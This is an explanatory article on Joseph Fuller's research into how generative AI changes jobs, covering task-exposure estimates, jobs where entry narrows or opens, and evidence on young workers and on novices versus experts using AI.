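# Joseph Fuller on which workers gain and lose from generative AI

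## Who is Joseph Fuller, and why start from tasks instead of jobs?

Joseph Fuller is a professor of management practice at Harvard Business School who studies how technology changes jobs, hiring and skills. Much of Fuller's recent work concerns generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code and images on request. Fuller argues that it takes over tasks before whole jobs, that it closes some entry-level routes into a career while opening others, and that for now it makes expertise more valuable. In an interview for OpenAI's *The Future of Work Series* (2025), Fuller was "bullish" about what AI can do for organizations and "slightly more bearish or anxious" about what it will do to society unless someone manages the change carefully.

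Fuller came to the study of work from consulting. As a Harvard student, Fuller was a research assistant to Michael Porter, a scholar of business strategy, and after business school became the first employee of Monitor Group, a consultancy that applied Porter's ideas to companies. Fuller ran its commercial consulting until 2006 and stayed on as an adviser until Deloitte bought the firm in 2012, according to *Joseph B. Fuller*, a short biography from Harvard's Belfer Center.

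Fuller began studying the workforce partly by accident. In *AI and the Future of Work*, from the podcast MINDWORKS, Fuller recalled joining the Harvard faculty and looking at a survey of the business school's alumni about American competitiveness. The alumni thought the US workforce had been a great strength but was quickly ceasing to be one. Fuller asked who was studying this, learned that nobody was, and started to. The work grew into Managing the Future of Work, a project Fuller leads with Bill Kerr, who studies immigration and the movement of talent. Fuller later founded a second Harvard group, the Project on Workforce, with the economist David Deming to study upward mobility and skills gaps.

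Before generative AI arrived, Fuller was known for research on workers whom employers overlook and on degree inflation, which is when employers demand a college degree for jobs that people without one can do. In an interview with Roy (2022), Fuller described how hiring software rejects applicants who have a gap of more than six months on their résumé, no degree, or a criminal conviction, whatever their skills. Fuller estimated that this affects more than 25 million Americans and attributed it more to an excessive focus on efficiency than to bias. Employers were using these criteria as crude stand-ins for the ability to do the work, which naturally raises the question of what the work consists of.

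Fuller writes for executives, union leaders and state labor officials. On MINDWORKS they praised the work of labor economists as brilliant but complained that it is "not actionable" for anyone except the editor of a journal. In Arkaro Insights' *The Steam Engine Mistake Companies Are Repeating with AI*, a podcast from spring 2026, Fuller said their own work is "not deeply academic, peer-reviewed journal work". That is a reasonable choice of audience, but it means Fuller's numbers often circulate before the method has been set out and reviewed by other specialists, as a journal would normally require.

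Fuller also has commercial ties to the subject. The exposure research described below is a collaboration with Accenture, a consulting and technology company that has run 12,000 generative AI projects since 2023, according to Forrester's *Your AI Reinvention Needs An Engine*. Fuller sits on the board of Aera Technology, which sells AI software for business decisions. Fuller named Aera as a promising example in the OpenAI interview and again on MINDWORKS, where they disclosed the board seat. *Professor Joseph Fuller*, a profile on the website of the advisory firm Hakluyt, also lists Fuller as a board member of Helios Consulting and chair of Western Governors University, a large online university. Fuller also advises chief executives on AI for a fee.

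Accenture, Aera and anyone who advises on AI benefit if executives expect it to reorganize work on a large scale, which is a reason to ask for the method behind any large figure. But Fuller has also made a prediction that is bad for consulting, telling OpenAI that at least half the revenue of professional services firms was highly likely to suffer.

### What AI does to a task

A task is one identifiable piece of work within a job, such as checking an invoice against a contract. Fuller's example on MINDWORKS is the accounts payable clerk, who pays a company's suppliers. When a bill arrives, the clerk has to know whether the company has a claim against the supplier, what it owes under the contract, and whether it is trying to hold on to cash in that region. Fuller calls this routine cognitive work, meaning mental work that follows set rules and varies little. Automation means that AI does a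 task in place of a worker, as when software applies these rules and releases the payment.

Another of Fuller's examples is the monthly update that somebody has to write for a division's controller from the sales and inventory reports. A bot with access to the last 20 updates can draft it. The worker then spends about an hour improving the prose and looking for false statements, instead of a dreaded half day on the whole update. This is augmentation, where the worker still does the task but AI helps them do it faster or better. Whether a task is automated or augmented depends on how narrowly it is defined, since the bot automates the drafting but augments the work of producing the update.

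Displacement, by contrast, happens to people. It means that workers lose jobs, or never get them, because AI does the work. Missed hires are easy to overlook, since a department can shrink for years without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's own customers, so the finding may not apply to employers in general, but it shows why a count of layoffs would understate displacement.

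Exposure is the share of a job's working hours that AI could automate or augment, not a forecast of job losses.

The reasoning for starting from tasks is older than generative AI. As Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the tasks that a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labor market, and the tasks that complement it tend to gain it. Most jobs contain some of each, so a list of tasks gives at least some idea of whether a worker will gain or lose, while a job title gives little.

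One of Fuller's own stories illustrates a weakness of this approach. An AI applying a company's credit rules turns down a firm whose accounts look bad. An experienced employee knows that the firm is developing a critical technology for the company's next product, that the two have done business for 50 years, and that a rival is waiting to step in. Knowing when to break the rule is part of the job, but it may not appear on any list of tasks. HumRRO, an American research organization that studies people at work, has made a similar criticism of the field. It reviewed 19 prominent studies of AI's impact and found that most concentrated on tasks and paid much less attention to broader models of the job.

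### The model built with Accenture

Fuller's exposure model covers the roughly 900 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. The basic procedure for any such model is to list an occupation's tasks, estimate how many hours each task takes, judge whether AI could automate it, augment it or neither, and add up the hours.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a clerk works 40 hours a week. AI can automate the 16 hours spent matching bills to contracts and augment the 8 hours spent writing reports, but it doesn't affect the 16 hours spent talking to suppliers. The clerk's exposure is 24 hours out of 40, or 60%.

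Accenture had made ratings of this kind before. In a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Arnab Chakraborty described a report by Accenture and the World Economic Forum that sorted more than 19,000 tasks across 867 occupations into four groups: high potential for automation, high potential for augmentation, low potential for either, and unaffected because the task didn't involve language. The model Fuller worked on may not sort tasks the same way.

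Fuller gave the main results aloud in the OpenAI interview, in the summer of 2025. The average impact was about 41% of working hours, counting automation and augmentation together. Fuller immediately added that an average over 900 jobs "isn't a very interesting number", and the spread bears this out. Roofers came last, with a productivity gain of about 9%. For credit analysts, financial analysts and similar white-collar workers, the share of work that AI could do economically went "well into the 70s and 80s". (The word "economically" matters here. It implies a test of cost as well as of ability.)

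A full written account has been slow to appear. In that interview, Fuller expected to publish later in 2025. By spring 2026, the date given on Arkaro Insights for the related study of six industries was "probably in June". The Harvard Project on Workforce's *AI & the Future of Work* publication list, which runs to June 2026, includes other work by Fuller on AI but no report on this model. Boles (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet*, described the collaboration with Accenture Research again that September. Without the task ratings and the hours behind them, an outsider cannot check why a financial analyst scores near 80%.

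The ratings also reflect AI "as we currently understand it", as Fuller put it in 2025, when Fuller also said that the technology had advanced faster than predicted. AI may now be able to do tasks that raters marked as out of reach that year, so the 2025 figures probably understate what it can do at the end of 2026.

Other estimates land in the same region, though they measure somewhat different things:

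- In 2023 Accenture picked out 200 language tasks by hand and estimated that generative AI would affect 40% of working hours. Its account in Fortune (2023) insisted that this did not mean the loss of 40% of jobs.
- McKinsey put the share of US work hours that existing technology could in theory automate at about 57%, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job*, reported the same warning.
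- A 2026 Accenture report expects AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out work in several steps, to affect more than 50% of working hours on average, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

Accenture's 40%, Fuller's 41% and Accenture's later 50% come from separate exercises with different scopes, so the apparent rise may only reflect those differences.

Any flaws in the task list carry over to all such figures. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports on a Stanford project in which researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O*NET. Such gaps can change an exposure score substantially. If a model rates half of a job's listed work as exposed, but a quarter of the week goes on unlisted tasks that AI cannot help with, true exposure is 37.5%. If AI is good at the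 unlisted tasks, the model's score is too low.

Exposure is also different from use. Bick and colleagues surveyed American workers about what they do with generative AI and found that exposure scores explain some of the variation in use between occupations and tasks, "but far from all". In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used it.

### From hours to headcount

Suppose AI saves a ten-person team 40% of its hours. Six people can then produce the old output, and all ten can produce 67% more. How many people the team needs depends on how much customers want. If they want no more than before, it needs six. If they want 30% more, it needs 7.8, and if they want 67% more, it needs all ten. If they want even more, the team will hire.

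A good deal therefore depends on whether demand can grow, which varies with the work. A company might well commission 67% more software if it became cheaper, but it won't receive 67% more bills because paying them has become cheaper. Boston Consulting Group (2026) accounts for this by estimating a role's automation potential, then asking separately whether AI substitutes for the worker or augments them, and whether demand for the output can expand.

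Saved hours can also be wasted. Fortune (2026) describes a model by Accenture and Wharton of a $60 billion company in which, by 2028, about a third of the productivity gains are freed hours rather than direct cost savings. Unless managers deliberately redirect those hours, the gain is lost. This is a projection, but a plausible one.

Saving 40% of hours is different from becoming 40% more productive. If AI saves a share *s* of the hours, output per hour rises by *s*/(1 − *s*), so a 40% saving makes workers 67% more productive. A productivity gain of *p* saves *p*/(1 + *p*) of the hours, so workers who become 40% more productive save only 29% of their time. The team of ten would then need about seven people for its old output, instead of the six it would need if AI saved 40% of the hours.

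Fuller's spoken figures use both measures. The average and the analysts' figure are shares of hours or of work, while the roofer's 9% is a gain in productivity. Fuller gives another productivity gain in the OpenAI interview, where he says AI coding tools can make a typical software engineer almost 60% more productive. The table converts each figure into both units, using 75% for the analysts.

| Worker | Fuller's figure | Hours saved on the old output | Extra output from the old hours |
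|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | about 9% more productive | 8% | 9% |
| Software engineer | almost 60% more productive | about 37% | almost 60% |
| Average of about 900 occupations | about 41% of hours affected | up to 41% | up to 69% |
| Credit or financial analyst | 75% of work | up to 75% | up to 300% |

The choice of unit hardly matters for roofers, but it does for the engineer. The engineer's 60% is far above the average of 41%, but the engineer's figure in hours saved is about 37%, which could be above or below the average worker's.

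It could be either, because the last two rows include the words "up to". AI doesn't necessarily save every hour it affects. The invented clerk had 24 exposed hours in a 40-hour week, or 60%. If AI takes over the 16 hours of matching bills and halves the 8 hours of report writing, it saves 20 hours, or 50% of the week. The clerk can then get through twice as much work, if there is that much to do.

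## Which beginners lose a way in, and which gain one?

AI saves more time on some team members' work than on others'. If it does the work of the newest members, an employer can stop hiring beginners while the experienced staff stay busy. But if it does the difficult part of the job that used to keep beginners out, the employer can consider people it would once have rejected. Fuller expects both to happen, in different occupations.

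Fuller developed this argument with Matt Sigelman, president of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market through job advertisements and career histories. In *Preparing for the Human Economy*, slides for an audience in Estonia, Sigelman (2024) predicted that AI would remove entry-level positions for marketing specialists and make database architect jobs more accessible. A more complete version of the argument appeared in Harvard Business Review in March 2025. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *How GenAI Could Change The Value of Expertise*, a short summary of that article, AI was poised to affect nearly 50 million US jobs. Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues (2025) set out the full argument that July in *The Expertise Upheaval*. Their co-authors were Michael Fenlon, formerly head of human resources at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, Erik Leiden and Gwynn Guilford.

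### Learning curves and pay

The argument depends on how much people improve at a job with experience. In a spring 2026 interview in Issues in Science and Technology, *The Key Lever for Increasing the Productivity of our Workforce Is Learning*, Sigelman compared a bus driver, whose work changes little between three weeks and 30 years of service, with a data scientist, who becomes far more capable over a career.

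The researchers inferred these learning curves from pay. If experienced people in an occupation earn much more than new ones, employers presumably think experience makes workers more valuable. Fuller told the workplace publication Charter that this holds "assuming the pricing mechanism for talent is rational". That is quite a large assumption. Pay can also rise because of seniority rules, or because weaker performers leave, leaving only stronger ones in the data.

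Wally Boston's *Using AI to Review a Paper*, a blog post that compares the 41-page report with AI-written summaries of it, describes the method in more detail. The researchers narrowed tens of thousands of occupations to 273, using the spread of pay within each occupation and a score for its exposure to AI. The exposure scores followed a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Boston points out that the raters in that paper knew language models well but did not work in the occupations they rated.

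In interviews, Fuller uses "mastery job" for a job in which beginners do rule-based tasks that AI can take over, while experienced workers are worth much more. He uses "growth job" for one that more people could enter because AI does the technical task that kept them out. Sigelman and colleagues used the two names the other way round in print.

| | Entry narrows | Entry opens |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller's name in interviews | Mastery job | Growth job |
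| Name in the published report | Growth role | Mastery role |
| US workers | 17.8 million | 28.6 million |
| Published share of US workers | 12% | 19% |
| Share Fuller gave in speech | 12% | 17% |
| Published examples | Legal associates, marketing specialists | Network administrators, loan interviewers |

Fuller gave the shares as 17% and 12% when speaking in MINDWORKS's *AI's Expertise Upheaval*, and said growth jobs outnumber mastery jobs by about 40%. That is consistent with those shares, but the published headcounts differ by about 60%. The published figures are better to quote.

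Together the two groups have 46.4 million workers, the source of the "nearly 50 million" figure. The total includes everyone in these occupations, even people with decades of experience, so it is not the number of beginners who will lose or gain a job. AI also does not affect every occupation in a group equally. Boston describes "flattened pyramids", which employ many juniors and will need far fewer, and "severed pathways", which already have few junior posts and may lose them. In other occupations with many juniors, the researchers expect the traditional hierarchy to persist.

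One of the AI-written summaries that Boston posted quotes the report as finding that jobs that become harder to enter pay 28% more on average than those that become easier to enter, a difference of about $20,000 a year. They are also 51% more likely to require a college degree.

### A credit analyst and a contract lawyer

Fuller's example of a mastery job is the credit analyst, who decides whether a customer may buy on credit. In the first year, the analyst mostly applies the company's rules about the size of the account, its location and its payment history. AI does this well and cheaply. After three to five years, the analyst can handle complicated transactions, see when the rules need changing and catch the AI's mistakes. Employers still want analysts with that experience, but Fuller told MINDWORKS that they can't have them without first having beginners.

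AI can also reduce the need for beginners indirectly. An analyst with some experience may become productive enough with AI that the team never needs another first-year analyst. And as AI improves, workers need more experience to be worth hiring instead of it.

Fuller gave Charter an example of the opposite case, a company hiring a contract lawyer. The company has an AI system that can draw on the jurisdiction's contract law and every contract the company has digitized. The applicant with the highest grade in the contracts course has lost much of their advantage, since the system holds more of this information than they ever will. The company might choose someone more articulate, or an English major whose writing sample is better.

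In this example, AI changes who gets the job but does not increase the number of jobs. The English major gets the post that the top student would have had. Both presumably went to law school, so AI has not removed the largest barrier to becoming a lawyer.

The example is also awkward because the published report lists legal associates among the jobs that become harder to enter. PwC's *AI's surprising impact on job creation and wages* (2026) likewise treats law as work where AI does basic duties, such as summarizing documents, and people do the harder tasks. Both accounts could be right if law firms hire fewer juniors and choose them by different criteria.

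Fuller adds a caveat about growth jobs. "Hiring is always a relative phenomena," they said on MINDWORKS. Employers compare candidates with each other as well as checking that each is good enough, so a company that could hire someone without a degree may still prefer an applicant who has one. Fuller's earlier work on degree inflation gives good reason to expect this. Fuller still expects slow labor force growth and the rising importance of social skills to push employers to consider a wider range of people.

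### One hire in 200

Employers that hire fewer beginners may later run short of experts. Fuller told Charter about a professional services firm where roughly one hire in 200 rises to partnership exceptionally fast. AI could automate or augment 40% to 45% of its entry-level analysts' hours. If the firm therefore cuts its intake from 200 to 110, Fuller asked, how does it know that the exceptional person will be among the 110?

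Suppose each hire independently has a one-in-200 chance of being exceptional. The chance of at least one exceptional person among *n* hires is 1 − (199/200)ⁿ, which is about 63% for 200 hires and 42% for 110. The firm can now expect roughly one exceptional hire every two years instead of one a year.

The assumption of independence is probably too simple. When the firm looked back at its fastest risers, it found that many were unusual hires, such as a classics PhD who happened to be interviewed by an office head who had also studied classics. Fuller thinks an AI applying the firm's usual hiring rules would have passed over such people. The firm's chance of finding exceptional people can therefore depend more on whom it stops hiring than on how many. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that all the exceptional people come from 20 unusual hires, each with a one-in-20 chance of being exceptional.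 If the firm keeps all 20 when it cuts its intake, its chance of getting at least one exceptional person stays at about 64%, but if it cuts all 20, the chance falls to zero.

Fuller suggests ways to replace what beginners used to learn on the job. Companies could work out which experiences taught people the most and recreate them in simulations, or capture what experts know in a tool that a junior can talk to. He also imagines an AI tutor that asks the worker questions instead of waiting for the worker to ask. Sigelman and colleagues add structured mentoring, like that in an apprenticeship, and urge employers to work harder at keeping experienced staff instead of relying on high turnover.

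These are reasonable proposals, but companies have a weak incentive to pay for them, since a competitor can hire the expert they trained. Retaining workers reduces that risk but doesn't help people who never got a first job. Some employers already see the need. McKinsey Quarterly reported a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and talent leaders in which a third said AI had reduced the basic tasks from which juniors learn. Yet nearly three times as many respondents expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected it to cause a decrease.

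### What happened to two kinds of clerk

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) present a model that resembles Fuller's argument and test it on an earlier technology. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more training than others. A worker has to be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. If automation removes the expert tasks, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it removes the simple tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise, so pay rises but fewer people qualify.

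Their main example compares two groups of office workers during computerization. For accounting clerks, computers took over basic bookkeeping and left the problem-solving. For inventory clerks, they took over the tracking and pricing, leaving mostly counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson estimate that between 1980 and 2018:

- The number of accounting clerks fell by 32%, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose by 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17.
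- The number of inventory clerks rose by 175%, from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell by 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43.

A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so the researchers examined 303. They scored the expertise of each task by how rare and specialized the words in its description were, then compared the tasks in official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and found the same pattern. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on what this implies for AI, Autor and Thompson estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's required expertise raises its pay by 18%.

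Accounting clerks resemble Fuller's mastery jobs, and inventory clerks resemble his growth jobs. The comparison supports Fuller's central point that two jobs with similar exposure can go in opposite directions. It also suggests that if AI makes a job easier for newcomers to enter, the people already in it may earn less.

The match isn't perfect. In the model, accounting clerks become scarcer because fewer people can do the work, while Fuller's credit analysts become scarcer because employers need fewer beginners. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that a similar fall in employers' need for workers could explain their data, if clerks became so productive that demand for their work ran out. Their figures also cover whole occupations, so they cannot show what happened to new entrants.

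Pay won't necessarily fall in every growth job, because AI also makes workers more productive. In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) extended the model to include both easier entry and higher productivity, using AI ratings of 19,265 tasks. In their simulation, easier entry reduced pay inequality between occupations, but productivity gains increased it by more. The very top occupations did best, because few people could enter them even after a large drop in the required expertise.

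### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on beginners is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month and ranks their occupations by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations started with, they ended with 89 instead of the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace, a shortfall of 19%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

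Much of the detail fits Fuller's account of mastery jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks. In a companion piece, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that experienced workers had gained ground in occupations that rely on knowledge picked up through practice.

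It is much less clear whether AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. Without adjustments, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the drop to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, so the true figure could be zero.

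This adjustment is hard to interpret. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. But if AI mainly affects graduate jobs, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to the graduate market alone.

Timing is another problem, because *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that conditions in exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had only returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it. The gap also widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*,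 last updated in October 2026, describes declines that "not only persist, but deepen".

Other datasets give mixed results:

- *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Chandar, one of the researchers behind the payroll study, that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a national household survey. It also cites a study of companies that adopted AI, where junior employment fell relative to senior employment, mainly through slower hiring.
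- *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research on workers aged 20 to 29 in which the link between exposure and employment was negative but not statistically significant after accounting for remote work and the recession.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on overall employment, and a British one that found slower hiring at highly exposed firms, especially for junior positions.

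Sigelman is also fairly cautious about the cause. *The Most Durable Jobs in the AI Era* describes AI as one of several forces affecting early careers, along with a flood of college graduates and companies that try to grow with fewer people.

Hiring of young people has probably weakened in US occupations exposed to AI, and AI plausibly explains some of the decline, though nobody has established how much. Managers' answers are consistent with AI playing a role where the work is simple. In the survey behind *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner when tasks were more complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale.

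### Have growth jobs opened up?

There is much less evidence for the other half of Fuller's argument. To support it convincingly, a study would need to show employers using AI to hire people they would previously have rejected, such as network administrators without the usual qualifications. No study has yet clearly shown this for the growth jobs that Sigelman and colleagues identified in the United States.

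Some evidence conflicts with this. Growth jobs depend on technical knowledge that people can learn from courses and manuals, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers has fallen in occupations that rely on such knowledge. For example, one summary that Boston posted lists software developers among the jobs where AI could do most to break down barriers, but the Stanford dashboard shows large declines among developers aged 22 to 25. AI may well have made programming easier to learn while reducing the number of beginners that companies want.

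Job advertisements show a similar pattern. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) divides jobs by whether AI takes over their complex tasks or their basic ones. The first group makes up 52% of advertised jobs and is falling behind, while the second makes up 22% and is thriving. PwC's first group includes IT systems administrators, a job close to one of the published examples of jobs that should open up. But these figures measure vacancies, and a job with fewer vacancies could still be taking a wider mix of people.

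Jobs for beginners have not disappeared. PwC counted about 11 million early-career job advertisements worldwide in 2025, up from 7.3 million in 2018, Fortune (2026) reported. But in the United States, employers seem to be expecting more of beginners. Since 2019, entry-level roles that require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership, have grown by 35%, while other entry-level roles have declined by 10%, according to IrishCentral.

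The closest thing to an observed growth job comes from Brazil. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a 2026 study by de Souza, which used official software records and found that AI in production settings increased the employment of young and low-skilled workers by letting them do complex tasks that used to require expertise. Fuller describes the same mechanism, though most of the American examples involve a different kind of work.

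It may be too early to tell. In a version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's model where workers need time to retrain, only about 80% of the effect of easier entry on pay inequality arrives within nine years. In a February 2026 interview, *Unpacking the Talent Shift That AI Could Spark* (Silverthorne, 2026), Fuller predicted only that generative AI "could" open more roles to people who lack credentials or experience, provided that they know how to use AI.

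## Does AI help less-experienced workers more than experts?

In the 2025 interview with Charter, Fuller said that current AI "increases the premium on expertise" because experts ask it more precise and provocative questions and are much more likely to notice when its answer is wrong. Employers would have little reason to pay for experience if AI could make a beginner as good as an expert.

Fuller calls a plausible but false answer a confabulation instead of a hallucination, explaining on MINDWORKS that the AI constructs a perfectly logical but badly flawed story from its training data. A generalist may accept the story because it seems coherent, or may reject a good idea because it looks strange. Fuller's example of the second mistake is a move an AI made in a game of Go, which experts thought daft until it proved brilliant about 100 moves later.

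Companies used to look for "prompt engineers", who understood how language models work and how to phrase a request. Fuller thinks this job is giving way to the "context engineer", who knows the field and the company. The context window, the amount of material a model can take into account at once, has reached a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in Google's Gemini. Fuller argues that with that much material, AI can produce deeper insights and more convincing mistakes, so it matters more that the user can tell them apart.

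The employee in Fuller's credit example, who knows why the company should keep a supplier that its rules would reject, is a context engineer. Fuller adds that the reason could simply be that the company values standing by old partners in a bad year. But the employee could write down most of their reasons, and then the AI could weigh them too. The scarce skill would then be recognizing that those reasons matter.

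Fuller doesn't seem to have commented directly on the experiments that compare novices with experts. On MINDWORKS, Fuller called Erik Brynjolfsson's work "absolutely seminal" but didn't discuss its findings on novices, which are hard to reconcile with the idea of a growing premium.

### Customer service

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents. Their company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could ignore. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

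The often-quoted 34% gain for novices comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's 2023 working paper, which reported an overall average gain of 14%. Business Data Solutions (2026), summarizing the published version, puts the gain for less-skilled agents at about 30%. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, agents with two months' experience who used the AI assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience who didn't.

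The tool ran on GPT-3, and the data start in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. But a later trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba found a similar pattern with a newer model. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 agents, about half of whom were randomly chosen to receive an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Customer ratings rose by 0.81 points on a five-point scale for the fifth of agents with the worst previous ratings, and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth with the best.

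The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Ratings rose by only 0.04 points across all agents, and people selected for an unusually bad month tend to improve anyway, just as those selected for a good month tend to slip. The gains in speed are less prone to this problem and also went mainly to weaker agents. Chats became 5.9% shorter for the lowest-rated fifth but did not get detectably shorter for the top two-fifths.

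The best agents did worse with the AI, and Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted their routine of handling several chats at once. Too much trust in the AI doesn't explain the decline, since these agents used it least. All the agents had less than a year in the job, so the trial compares weak and strong beginners rather than beginners and veterans.

### Consultants doing data science

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied what happens when people use AI for work they have never learned to do. They gave data-science tasks to 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. A randomly chosen group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in it. The others received training in Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and similar resources. Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two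 tasks, which were designed to be too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone.

The ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher than the consultants without it on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. As a group, they still did worse than professional data scientists working without AI. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the other consultants. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

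The ChatGPT group also became worse than the others at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. This fits Fuller's worry that generalists may not know when to be suspicious.

A small experiment shows how such a mistake can go unnoticed. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in. Left to itself, the agent built the stand-in from the same facts it then used for the prediction. That is like defining a likely leaver as someone who works late, then finding that working late predicts leaving. The resulting model seems more than 90% accurate but doesn't help the company predict who will leave.

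The instructions warned about the missing information, yet 11 of the 15 participants who presented a trained model made this error. People who left more of the work to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid answer. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's assumptions, but they finished less of the task. The study had 20 participants, so this is only suggestive, but it is the behavior we would expect if Fuller's second reason is right.

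### Software developers

The strongest 2026 evidence on experience is consistent with Fuller's view. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions in more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They then followed about 100,000 American developers up to the end of 2024, comparing each developer's output at different times.

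Newcomers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%, but only senior developers had a statistically significant gain in contributions. Going from no AI to using it for 29% of code, the US average, raised a senior developer's contributions by 6.2%.

Developers chose when to use AI, so a busy project could have raised both their AI use and their output. The researchers also counted contributions without judging their quality. Still, the sample is very large and covers years of ordinary work rather than a short test.

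More recent data cover AI agents, which write and run code over many steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code, up to April 2026. The more people knew about the subject of the work, the more Claude did per instruction. According to ZR Research's *Who the Agent Rewards*, about 15% of novices' sessions met the strictest standard of success, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediates and experts.

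Anthropic sells the tool. The ratings reflect the expertise people showed in the session, so a session that goes well may make its user look more expert. Taken at face value, the figures also suggest that most of the benefit comes from being competent and that being an expert adds little more.

Fuller's first reason, that experts ask better questions, has weaker support. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned 179 students to study how language models work, either with ChatGPT or with any resources except language models. Skill at prompting ChatGPT and checking its answers predicted who gained most from it, but prior knowledge didn't. So good questions may come from practice with AI as much as from knowledge of the field. But the students were mostly engineering undergraduates, and the study can't show how much a true expert would have gained.

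### Why a more productive novice may still not get hired

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of work. Support agents see the same problems repeatedly, and an AI can learn good answers from their colleagues' past chats. A data-science project has fewer ready answers and more points where a mistake can go unnoticed.

In customer support, the evidence goes against Fuller. Suppose a novice resolves two issues an hour and an expert three. If AI makes the novice 30% faster and leaves the expert's speed unchanged, the expert's lead shrinks from 50% to about 15%. Unless experts are valuable in some other way, their pay premium should fall.

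That still doesn't mean the novice gets hired. The experiments compare a novice who has AI with a novice who doesn't, while an employer can also compare the novice with AI alone. Hiring the novice pays only if

value of novice with AI − value of AI alone > cost of the novice.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a first-year credit analyst costs $30 an hour and handles four applications an hour, or $7.50 each. With AI, the analyst handles ten, at $3 each. If AI alone can process an application for 50 cents, including spot checks by a senior colleague, the analyst still costs six times as much per application, despite being two and a half times as productive as before. This is what Fuller means by saying that a bot will economically "dominate" a first-year credit analyst.

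The experiments above mostly leave out this comparison. Wiles and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that ChatGPT couldn't do alone, and Alibaba's customers reached a human agent only after a chatbot had failed to help them, so in both cases a person still had something to add.

Novices also have to compete with AI for senior workers' attention. Experienced workers have traditionally handed tasks to juniors and checked the results, but *Will AI Replace Juniors?* suggests that they may now hand the tasks to AI and check its results instead. A junior who works faster with AI doesn't help a senior who can get the same draft directly from AI.

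AI can make it harder to see which novices are worth hiring. In the experiment described in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), chatbot users with stronger coding backgrounds scored higher on a first task than those with weaker ones, but everyone who used a coding agent scored highly. Background still predicted how well people understood the code. An employer who judged applicants by the finished task would have missed that difference in understanding.

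### Does the premium leave room for newcomers?

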